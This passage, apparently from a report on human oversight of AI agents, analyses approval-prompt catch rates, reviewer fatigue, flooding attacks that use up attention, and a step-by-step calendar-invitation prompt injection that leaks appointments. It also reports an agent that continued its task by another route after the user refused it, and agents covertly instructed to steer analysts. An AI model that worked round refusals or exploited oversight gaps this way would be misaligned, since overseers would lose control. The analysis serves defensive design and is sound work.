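Other experiments have produced much higher catch rates. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description of each action refused 45 percent of the harmful requests. When Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, those who approved each action separately let through 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Half the requests in the Hossain study were harmful, so participants had good reason to look closely. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which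 is closer to ordinary use. Catch rates seem to depend heavily on such conditions, so 13.6 percent shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of human reviewers.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, which partly answers the objection that the testers weren't working on their own projects. It took sessions that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a business's live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

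But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned that the automated reviewer was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for the systems where a mistake does the most harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in Claude Code overall.

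The company was defending a change to its own product, and it says only that the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the planted commands were of these kinds, the test favored auto mode. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. But he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. He imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. He doesn't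 see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. As with the installation guide, the command fits the task, and the danger comes from whoever published the tool.

### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. In March, the company reported 93 percent. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users are clicking without reading.

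The approval rate, the share of all prompts that users accept, can't show this by itself. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses that one and approves the other 999, which gives an approval rate of 99.9 percent. By that standard, 97 percent is too low. The following invented reviewers each answer 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
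|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Spots every danger, but also dislikes some harmless requests | 10 of 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Misses every danger and dislikes some harmless requests | 0 of 10 | 300 | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every attack and the other stops none. The general relationship is

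approval rate = h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f),

where h is the share of prompts that are harmful, c is the catch rate, and f is the rate of false refusals, meaning the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. When h is very small, the first term almost vanishes, and the approval rate is close to 1 − f. It then mainly measures how often people turn down harmless requests. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, raising the catch rate from zero to 100 percent would lower the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

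Nobody has published the value of h for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough indication. It used a model to classify almost a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Users presumably want most irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, so the harmful share should be smaller. The harmful share among permission prompts could be higher, because products often let the safest actions run without asking.

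The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also ambiguous. Users went from refusing seven prompts in 100 to refusing three. They may have grown more careless, but newer models may also make fewer requests that deserve a refusal. The people who answer prompts may have changed too, since a quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that turns the prompts off.

### Measuring whether users can tell the difference

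A catch rate can also mislead, because a user who refuses every request catches every attack. Measuring how well users tell harmful requests from harmless ones requires both the catch rate and the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests they refuse. A simple measure subtracts the false refusal rate from the catch rate. A user who refuses at random scores about zero, since they refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often, and a user who makes no mistakes scores 100 points.

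By this measure, people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment scored 36.7 points with a short description of the action and 61.6 points with the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The ledger made them more suspicious in general, since they refused 14.2 percent of the harmless requests instead of 8.3 percent, but it also made them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

When attacks are rare, most of the requests that users refuse would be harmless, even if users can tell harmful requests from harmless ones this well. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and people answered as they did with the ledger, they would refuse about 142 harmless requests in every 1,000 and, on average, less than one harmful one. Few people would tolerate having to stop an agent so often for nothing, which is one reason to expect them to refuse less often in ordinary use than in an experiment.

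Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts its testers refused. If they refused 3 percent, like ordinary users, their score would be about 11 points. If they refused 13.6 percent, the same rate as for harmful prompts, their score would be zero, and the 143 refusals would be no evidence that they could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The first case seems more likely, but the published numbers are consistent with both.

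There is also no figure for how often the automated reviewer blocked harmless actions in the experiment. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, Anthropic found that the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. The reviewer is therefore unlikely to have reached 89 percent by blocking almost everything, although the two results come from different tests, and Anthropic changed the software between them.

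### Why users reject plans more often than actions

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. Anthropic treats this as evidence that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, since plans appear less often than action prompts and take less technical knowledge to judge.

But the gap could arise even if users were equally careful with both, because a plan contains many decisions and disliking any one of them is enough reason to reject it. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each, the user would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39 percent, of such plans. Real objections aren't independent and plans vary in length, so this figure is only illustrative.

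Users may also refuse plans and individual actions for different reasons. Someone who rejects a plan may want a different design, and asking for changes before the work begins takes little effort. Users who accept a plan have already agreed to much of what follows, so they should have fewer reasons to refuse the individual actions. The users who ask for plans may also be those who like to keep control.

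Anthropic found that people interrupted Claude Code most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions. This supports the idea that many objections concern the quality of the work, but it doesn't show how users respond to a harmful plan.

Users may also refuse few actions because they supervise the agent by interrupting it instead. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5 to about 9 percent, where a turn is the work that follows a user's message. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, because many seem to watch the work and step in when needed. Interruptions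 probably rise partly because users who have switched off the prompts can only object by interrupting. Watching also works better for a mistaken edit than for a malicious script, which may finish before the user notices it.

### What practitioners say about their own decisions

Software practitioners describe themselves as much more attentive than Anthropic's testers appeared to be. In the October 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the permission questions. Of these, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, 76.6 percent said they took more care with requests to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 56.1 percent said they would never grant an agent root access, which gives full control of the machine.

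These are stated intentions from volunteers who may care about the subject more than most, and the testers were different people. Both results can still be true, because a person can take more care with a deletion only if they notice that the prompt is about one. Someone who approves by habit may not notice, however firmly they believe they would refuse.

Among the practitioners, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had stopped worrying after seeing many similar requests. Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read nothing before testing whether it worked.

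Quick approvals can be reasonable. In the survey, 98.1 percent of respondents were more willing to allow read-only access, and 82.2 percent were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. Salerno and colleagues also found that some interviewees relied on such an environment and paid less attention to the prompts inside it. These users may have already made the important security decision when they chose to isolate the agent.

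A refusal may also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Experiments usually count a refusal as a success, but if the agent can reach the same result through an action that needs no approval, the refusal only delays that result. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that tools should let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach.

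### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

People also supervise agents that operate a browser through its screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, Tang, Chen and colleagues tested them on dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. They built 16 websites that resembled online shops, social networks and video services, each with one such design. Examples include a pre-ticked box to share data, a confusingly worded consent question, and terms that hide what the site will collect.

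Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. The supervision was simulated: participants watched a recording of Operator, which they could pause. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
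| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Demand for unnecessary information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In Tang and colleagues' results, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 10 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, although Tang and colleagues write that this was true in 14. In four tasks everyone avoided the manipulation either way, and in two people did worse when supervising. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so the difference between 40 and 25 percent comes from very few answers.

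The five designs in the table matter most for approval prompts because they are the ones where Operator stopped to ask the user when the researchers tested it without a supervisor. In the other 11 tasks, it avoided the manipulation on its own. Participants supervising the agent avoided the manipulation at least 90 percent of the time in those 11 tasks, but 25 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the task, in the five where it needed their answer.

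Supervisors often avoided manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This caution is useful, but every website in the study contained a manipulative design, so the results don't measure how often the same people would have stopped a harmless task.

People also looked at less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website. An alert that shows only the agent's next action could similarly distract users who need to consider where the instructions came from.

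### No test of the trust question itself

None of the studies discussed here tests how well people answer the trust question. A test would show people genuine and malicious content that an agent had retrieved, ask whether they trusted it, and check whether they were right. Anthropic's testers judged commands, Salerno and colleagues asked people to describe their habits, and Tang and colleagues studied what people did on manipulative websites, with and without an agent.

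*The Obvious Invisible Threat* reports a somewhat closer experiment, which tested six agents and 39 people on 234 web pages containing attacks, many of them embedded in the surrounding content. The people also fell for many of the attacks, and the paper concludes that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent failures. But reacting to a page is different from answering an alert that names the source and explains what the agent will do with the text.

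The results on dangerous commands don't apply directly to that alert, because a careful reader can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text, while the fake PhotoSort guide may contain nothing suspicious. The results still raise a concern about attention, since someone who doesn't read a prompt can't judge a publisher any better than a command. Trust questions might get more attention if they appeared less often than action approvals.

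The agent's own opinion could also affect the answer. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers secretly instructed each agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. When the agent argued against a preference an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched in 60 percent of cases.

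These analysts weren't making mistakes by agreeing, because both options were defensible, whereas only one answer is safe when the guide is fake. If the agent has read the guide and tells the user it looks genuine, the user's approval may mostly repeat the agent's judgement, which the attacker's text may already have influenced.

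## Setting how often to ask and testing the answers

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If tiredness or habit causes that fall, each question makes the user less attentive to later ones, and an alert about a harmless email can leave them less likely to notice a malicious guide an hour later. A builder therefore has to decide which questions are worth asking, and needs a way to check whether users answer them correctly.

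### The chance of asking and the chance of refusing

When a system relies on the user to stop an attack, the system must ask about it and the user must then refuse. So

protection = d × c,

where d is the chance that a harmful case raises a question and c is the catch rate, the chance that the user refuses it. Suppose a system asks about 90 percent of harmful cases and its users refuse 15 percent of those. It stops 13.5 percent of attacks. If the builder widens the rule to cover every harmful case, and the extra questions push the catch rate down to 10 percent, protection falls to 10 percent. A wider rule helps only if it raises d by a larger factor than it lowers c.

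IsolateGPT has the opposite problem. It raised four alerts in 97 tasks, which would hardly tire anyone, but d was so small that even a user who answered every alert correctly couldn't have helped much.

Users can also reduce d to zero themselves by letting the agent run everything without asking. Zhong and colleagues report that some people do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. A builder whose agent asks about every action should include these users when estimating how many harmful cases will raise a question.

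### A simulation in which asking about everything is less safe

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off for a coding agent. He wrote 125 actions and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, so a lower threshold meant more questions.

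The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have answered C questions, their capacity. After that, each further question lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20 percent:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of questions so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches a dangerous action 60 percent of the time at question 45 and 20 percent of the time from question 65 on.

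| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the guard asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 questions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 questions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, safety was highest when the agent asked about less than everything. However, no people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the peak follows from the kind of fatigue he assumed. His simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers during a break, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

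The shares in the table shouldn't be copied as settings either. Two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, so even a perfect guard would have had to ask about two-thirds of them. The safest share to ask about would presumably be far lower where one action in a thousand is harmful.

Fatigue alone doesn't create the peak. Asking less helps only when the guard mostly drops harmless questions, because the dangerous ones then reach the reviewer sooner. If the guard dropped half of its questions at random, the reviewer's average catch rate would rise, but they would catch fewer dangerous actions in total. In this model a later question can't affect an earlier answer, so the reviewer would do no better on the remaining questions than on the first half of the full stream, and would lose whatever they would have caught in the second half. A builder should therefore reduce the number of alerts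 by choosing them better, rather than by showing only every other one.

Choosing better when to ask requires some agreement on what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, and agreement among the labels was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Although no human judges were involved, people who use agents probably differ in similar ways, and a threshold that suits one team may annoy another.

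### Attackers can use up the attention on purpose

In a second simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard asked the user about 88 percent of harmless actions, a stream of 50 harmless actions brought the attack's success rate to 40 percent, and a longer stream raised it to about 80 percent. The attacker needed a longer stream against a more selective guard, which asked about 26 percent. The attack failed until the stream reached about 100 actions, but by 250 it succeeded as often as it had against the first guard.

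The fake installation guide could do this naturally. If the agent passes each step to the shell as a separate command, thirty trivial steps before the harmful one would produce thirty alerts, all about the installation the user requested.

Kodathala and colleagues looked for defences against such floods in software that runs agents. Of the seven systems where they could measure this, none limited the number of approval requests within a run. Their own design limits how fast requests arrive and how many can wait at once, merges duplicates, and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time against a simulated approver. The lockout starts only after the user has refused several times, and a tired user may not refuse at all.

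### Thirty questions a day or eighty-two

Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would answer about 30 questions a day at PFI's rate on AgentDojo (1.49 alerts per task), or about 82 if the agent asked about every tool call (4.11 per task).

Suppose the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17 percent at the first question to 5 percent at the 51st and then stays there. The user would refuse an average of 13.5 percent of harmful requests if they were spread over 30 questions, but 8.7 percent if they were spread over 82. If the rate instead stayed at 17 percent for the first 50 questions and then dropped straight to 5 percent, the averages would be 17 and 12.3 percent. On either assumption, asking about every call lowers the catch rate by roughly a third.

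These numbers are only an illustration. Anthropic published two points on the curve, so its shape between them is a guess. The testers' refusals declined over a single session, whereas 20 tasks might fill a day with several breaks. The testers were also judging shell commands, not the sources of web pages.

The example still shows that a builder can gain only a little by asking less often. On these figures, cutting the number of questions from 82 to 30 raises the share of harmful requests refused by about five percentage points, and a user who got one question a day would refuse 17 percent. To get beyond 17 percent, the builder needs a question that a rested user can answer better, such as one that states the consequence of the action or makes the publisher easy to check.

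Asking about every call also gives the user two chances to stop an attack that needs two harmful calls, an advantage not visible in the averages. At a catch rate of 8.7 percent per call, the chance of refusing at least one would be 16.7 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for a single question. That holds only if the two answers are independent, and someone who approves by habit will probably approve both.

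### Security scores that assume a perfect user

PFI's published score of zero successful attacks doesn't measure how often users catch attacks, because Kim and colleagues counted every alert as a stopped attack. An agent that asked the user about every tool call also scored zero, although it had no other defence.

PFI's isolation stops planted instructions without the user's help, but only the user's refusal stops data injection. The results for the unprotected agent show how many tasks depend on each defence. With GPT-4o, at least one attack succeeded in 79 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. Data injection succeeded in 44 of the 97 (45.36 percent), and only prompt injection succeeded in the other 35.

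If users refused 13.6 percent of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop the attack in about 6 of those 44 tasks, and it would succeed in the other 38, or about 39 percent of all tasks. The table repeats the calculation for other catch rates. The middle two rates come from Hossain and colleagues, whose participants refused 45.0 percent of harmful requests with a short description and 75.8 percent with the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

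| Share of harmful requests the user refuses | Tasks attacked with PFI | Tasks attacked when the agent asks about every call |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as published) | 0% | 0% |
| 75.8% | 11% | 20% |
| 45.0% | 25% | 45% |
| 13.6% | 39% | 70% |
| 0% | 45% | 81% |

After the rescoring, PFI looks worse than its published score suggests, but much better than its rival. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, isolation would protect 35 tasks and the user's judgement would protect 6.

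PFI depends more on the user when the model itself resists planted instructions, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did. Without protection, attacks on that model succeeded in 38 of the 97 tasks, but 37 of those involved data injection, so isolation would have prevented only one. Newer models resist planted instructions even better. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, 0.09 percent of prompt injections succeeded against its latest models with no further safeguards. As fewer planted instructions succeed, more of the remaining risk comes from false content, and PFI's protection against that depends on how the user answers its alert.

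The calculation is limited because it combines numbers from very different studies and applies the same catch rate to every attack. The testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while the AgentDojo attacks used methods such as phishing links and false information, which people may find harder to recognise. PFI's alert names a source and shows the content, which could make these attacks easier to recognise.

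Under these assumptions, the 39 percent is best treated as an upper limit. PFI completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, and some attacks would have failed along with the task. Others might have raised two alerts, giving the user a second chance to stop them. The figure could be higher, though, because if the user approves a trust question, any instructions hidden in that text also enter the trusted agent's context. Some of the 35 tasks that isolation protects could then lose that protection.

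Kim and colleagues' combined measure, the Secure Utility Rate, depends on an even stronger assumption, that the user approves every genuine request and refuses every malicious one. The measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes while resisting attacks, and PFI reached 61.86 percent on AgentDojo. PFI raised about one and a half alerts per task, so it could hardly have completed so many tasks unless the test counted the alerts in harmless runs as approved. In the attack runs, the test counted them as refused.

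### Choosing which questions to keep

An agent also interrupts people with questions unrelated to security, and these take up the same attention. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) studied clarifying questions, such as which size a shopper wants. They gave eight models an interruption budget, a cap on the number of questions per task, and had a language model play the user.

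They also measured how much attention the questions required from the user. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75 percent of the time. In customer service tasks, agents asked 2.84 questions on average without a cap. Caps of one to three questions reduced the attention required by 36 to 73 percent, while the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their task score.

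A cap of this kind would be dangerous for security alerts, because the agent in these experiments goes ahead without asking once it reaches the cap, and an attacker could deliberately use up the allowed questions. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that a task's rules require, and security alerts would need a similar exemption. A builder could still cap clarifying questions to save the user's attention for alerts. If alerts must also be limited, any action that would trigger an alert beyond the limit should wait or run in isolation.

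Their test of whether a question is worth asking applies better here. The answer must be missing from the conversation, impossible to look up with tools, necessary for the task, and something the user can supply. A question about who wrote an entry on the user's own to-do list passes. The trust question about the PhotoSort guide fails the last condition for most users, and may also fail the second if the software could look up the publisher itself.

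Governments and companies have mostly proposed that the type of action should determine when an agent asks for approval. Nobody can realistically approve every step when an agent takes hundreds. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its governance framework for agents, asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. It lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. Microsoft similarly argued, in a response to a US government consultation, that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

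These rules would remove many pointless prompts. But running an installer is a high-stakes action whether the guide is genuine or fake, so a rule based on stakes would prompt the user in both cases, and the harmless cases will still outnumber the attacks. Rules based on uncertainty can also fail if the agent judges its own confidence, because an agent misled by an attacker may be quite confident. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports this kind of escalation.

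Many also suggest giving an agent more freedom once it has proved reliable. But Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A builder who measures reliability by how often users approve an agent's requests could therefore give more freedom to an agent whose requests users had stopped reading.

### Why approval records aren't enough

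A study of code review shows how hard it is to interpret such records. When a coding agent finishes a change to a shared project, it submits a pull request, and a person decides whether to accept it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of these requests over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Written comments on the code fell by 22 percent from each person's earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth.

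Over the same months, approval of human programmers' requests in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Those whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. But they did not measure the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

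Response times were also hard to interpret. The median time between a request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because requests waited longer in a queue, so the rise isn't good evidence that reviewers took more care. The time an alert spent on the screen would be a better measure of attention.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend watching for such changes, including fewer disagreements with the agent and fewer requests for extra information when the stakes rise. They also recommend planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. Planted errors avoid the ambiguity in Yu and colleagues' data because the tester knows the right answer.

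### A test with planted cases

For the PhotoSort alert, a test could work like this:

1. Write the cases in pairs. One alert concerns the genuine guide and the other a fake copy, published from an account that the testers control. The fake guide's script does nothing except record that it ran, so a wrong answer causes no damage.
2. Set the failure threshold before collecting any answers, for both the catch rate and the rate of false refusals.
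3. Choose at random, before each session, whether the case will appear early, in the middle or late. Otherwise, people who click quickly may be overrepresented among the late answers.
4. Record the answer, the number of earlier questions, the time the alert was on the screen, and whether the user checked the publisher.
5. Calculate the catch rate and the false refusal rate separately for each position.
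6. Tell users afterwards which cases were planted, and repeat the test some weeks later with new ones.

The catch rate that a company needs depends on how many successful attacks it would tolerate. If users answer n questions a month, a share h of them is harmful, and the company accepts at most T successful attacks, then

required catch rate = 1 − T / (n × h).

If 100 users each answered 30 questions a day, they would answer 60,000 in a month of 20 working days. If one question in 10,000 were harmful, they would face six attacks that month. They would have to refuse about 83 percent of the attacks to let through no more than one on average. If they refused only 13.6 percent, about five would succeed. Since nobody knows what share of questions is harmful, the company should repeat the calculation with several values.

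It also needs a limit on false refusals, because users could pass the first threshold by refusing everything. At 30 questions a day, a false refusal rate of 3 percent means each user blocks roughly one genuine request a day.

A company can't learn much about fatigue from a small test. It would need roughly 100 harmful cases early in sessions and another 100 late in sessions to have a good chance of detecting a fall as large as the one from 17 to 5 percent. Hossain and colleagues recorded both kinds of error over 960 decisions, but each person made only 12, too few to show what happens after fifty decisions.

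The number of planted cases also has to stay low, because people who expect attacks check more carefully. If each user got one harmful case a week, a hundred users would supply 100 results a week, and each user would see a planted attack about once in 150 questions. Real attacks are probably rarer than that, so the measured catch rate may still be somewhat too high.

The pattern of errors indicates what to change. If people refuse fake guides early in a session but not late, they need fewer questions or more breaks. If they miss the fakes even at the start, rest won't help, because the alert lacks information they need or requires them to judge something they can't know. If they refuse genuine and fake guides equally often, even a high catch rate is no evidence of judgement.

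### Costs and objections

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. An employer could introduce it to improve the alerts and later use the results in performance reviews. Reporting results only for groups would reduce that risk, but the employer could not then identify who missed a planted error and give them a break, another task or retraining, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

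A single miss is weak grounds for that anyway. Someone who catches 80 percent of planted cases will still miss one in five. A miss on the PhotoSort guide may also have more to do with the alert than with the person.

They also warn that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Users might learn what planted cases look like and refuse only those. They might also assume that any suspicious alert is a test, and approve a real attack because they believe nothing will happen. Varying the planted cases helps with the first problem. To address the second, users have to know that refusing is the right answer even in a test.

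Another objection is that people will adapt to agents without these measures, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that evaluating a search result takes less effort than following an agent's plan while it acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Their position paper includes no new experiment, and much of the evidence it cites on declining skills comes from other kinds of automation. Repeating the planted cases over several months would test the objection, because people should catch a larger share of them if they are adapting.

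Testing is harder in products for home users. An employer can tell staff in advance that tests will occur, but a company that secretly planted fake attacks in its customers' sessions would be deceiving people who hadn't agreed to be tested. It could ask for volunteers instead, but they would know that tests were coming and might be more careful than other customers, so a good result from them would be less informative than a bad one.

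## Storing the user's answer as a rule

The most direct way to ask users fewer questions is to remember their answers. Someone who let the agent use the company wiki on Monday probably doesn't want the same question on Tuesday. A standing rule is a stored answer that the agent applies to later cases without asking again. This saves the user's attention, but the rule also covers cases the user hasn't seen, including ones where an attacker added text to the source after the user approved it.

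### Trust once, trust always and trust never

PFI's alerts offer three answers, which Kim and colleagues modelled on phone permissions. Trust Once applies only to the current case. PFI stores a choice of Trust Always or Trust Never and applies it to later data with the same attributes, such as the source or the file's owner. The rule doesn't depend on the text itself, so choosing Trust Always for one article can cover everything the same site publishes afterwards.

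Trust Always can also permit more than the alert described. Suppose the user wants a news summary emailed to Alice, and PFI shows an alert because text from the web is about to enter an email. If the user chooses Trust Once, PFI releases the summary for that email, and the trusted agent still sees only a data ID. If the user chooses Trust Always, PFI classifies the source as trusted and puts its text directly into the trusted agent's context. If the next article contains a hidden order to delete the user's files, the trusted agent will read it with all the user's permissions. The user only approved using the source's text as data, but the stored answer also covers instructions in that text. A safer design would store separate permissions for quoting the source and for following its instructions.

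The answer "Trust Never" also needs a clear definition. PFI already treats unknown sources as untrusted, so this answer adds something only if PFI also refuses later requests without showing an alert. In Visual Studio Code, according to Microsoft, setting a shell command to "false" makes it require approval but doesn't block it. A user who thinks they have forbidden a command may still get a prompt for it and may approve it.

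Stored answers also vary in how much they cover. Apart from the first row, the examples below come from Microsoft's documentation for Visual Studio Code:

| What the answer attaches to | Example | What it covers later |
|---|---|---|
| A text | One version of an installation guide | Identical text only |
| A command prefix | "npm run build" | The same command with any further arguments |
| A site | https://example.com | Every page at that address, but not on its subdomains |
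| A folder | The project that contains a file | Every file in the folder |
| A supplier of tools | One MCP server | Every tool the server offers |

An MCP server is a program that supplies tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

A rule tied to an exact text is the safest, but it rarely spares the user a question because new emails and pages have new text. Broader rules spare the user more questions by covering things the user hasn't read. Even a rule that approves a command prefix can allow more than it appears to. For example, "npm run build" runs whatever script the project's settings list under "build", so anyone who can edit those settings can change what the approved command does.

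### A trusted mailbox can hold a stranger's words

Trusting a source means accepting that it is what it appears to be and that the agent may use it, while trusting its content means believing what it says or letting the agent act on it. People can easily confuse the two when the source belongs to them. For example, anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in their mailbox, yet the rule "Always trust my mailbox" sounds reasonable.

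In the earlier example of the trusted calendar, PFI lets the agent send the user's schedule to Alice without an alert. This is safe if only the user writes the entries, but many calendars also show invitations from other people. An attacker could send an invitation called "Budget meeting", with a note telling the assistant to email the user's appointments for the whole month to an outside address. The attack would then work as follows:

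1. The user asks the agent to send Alice today's schedule.
2. PFI puts the schedule into the trusted agent's context as ordinary text, including the attacker's note, because the calendar is on the trusted list.
3. If the model follows the note, it looks up the rest of the month in the calendar and writes a second email to the attacker.
4. The appointments also come from the trusted calendar, so the email contains no data ID and PFI doesn't show an alert.

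A public code repository has the same weakness, because strangers can report bugs and propose changes even if the user wrote all the code. If the user tells an agent to fix the latest bug, the agent will start by reading a stranger's description of it.

A rule could be based on the author instead of the container, for example by trusting calendar events that the user created or emails from Anna. PFI could support this where a tool records the owner of each item. Such a rule would exclude the attacker's invitation, but Anna might still forward a stranger's message, or an attacker might take over her account. The agent could quote her emails without asking but should still ask before following unusual instructions in them.

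### What a yes unlocks in a code editor

Code editors were storing users' answers about trust before they had agents. The first time someone opens an unfamiliar folder in the Theia editor, a dialog asks whether they trust whoever wrote the files in it. Theia largely follows the design of Visual Studio Code. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explained that this design relies on the user because the editor can't determine where code came from, while the user knows whether it is their own, their employer's, a friend's or a stranger's. Once the user says yes, the editor stops asking.

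The dialog appeared for every new folder, and Microsoft acknowledged complaints about it. According to Microsoft's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, a new folder now opens in Restricted Mode by default, with a banner instead of a dialog. The user can read and edit the files, and has to decide whether to trust the folder only when they want to run something. This is better than asking at the start, because people often open a project to find out whether they should trust it.

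Answering yes lifts many restrictions at once. In Restricted Mode, the editor turns agents off, blocks the terminal and debugging, and disables or limits some settings and extensions. A user who trusts the folder just to open a terminal also turns on agents and everything else that was restricted. MCP servers configured in the project's files can then start without a separate prompt. Zed, another code editor, opens every folder in a restricted mode for a similar reason: a settings file in the folder may require the editor to install and start such servers.

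If the user refuses to trust a folder, Gemini CLI also asks before every tool call there, even if the user had earlier turned on automatic acceptance everywhere else, according to Google. It is sensible for the refusal to take priority, because the user made the general choice without knowing about this folder.

Trusting a folder can also cover projects the user has never opened. In Visual Studio Code, trusting a parent folder covers all its subfolders. If someone trusts their downloads folder, a fake copy of PhotoSort saved there next month will be trusted automatically. Microsoft suggests keeping trusted and unreviewed projects under separate parent folders. Claude Code normally saves the answer for one directory, but in the user's home directory the answer lasts for only one session. The home directory usually contains most of a person's files, so a permanent yes there would cover too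 much.

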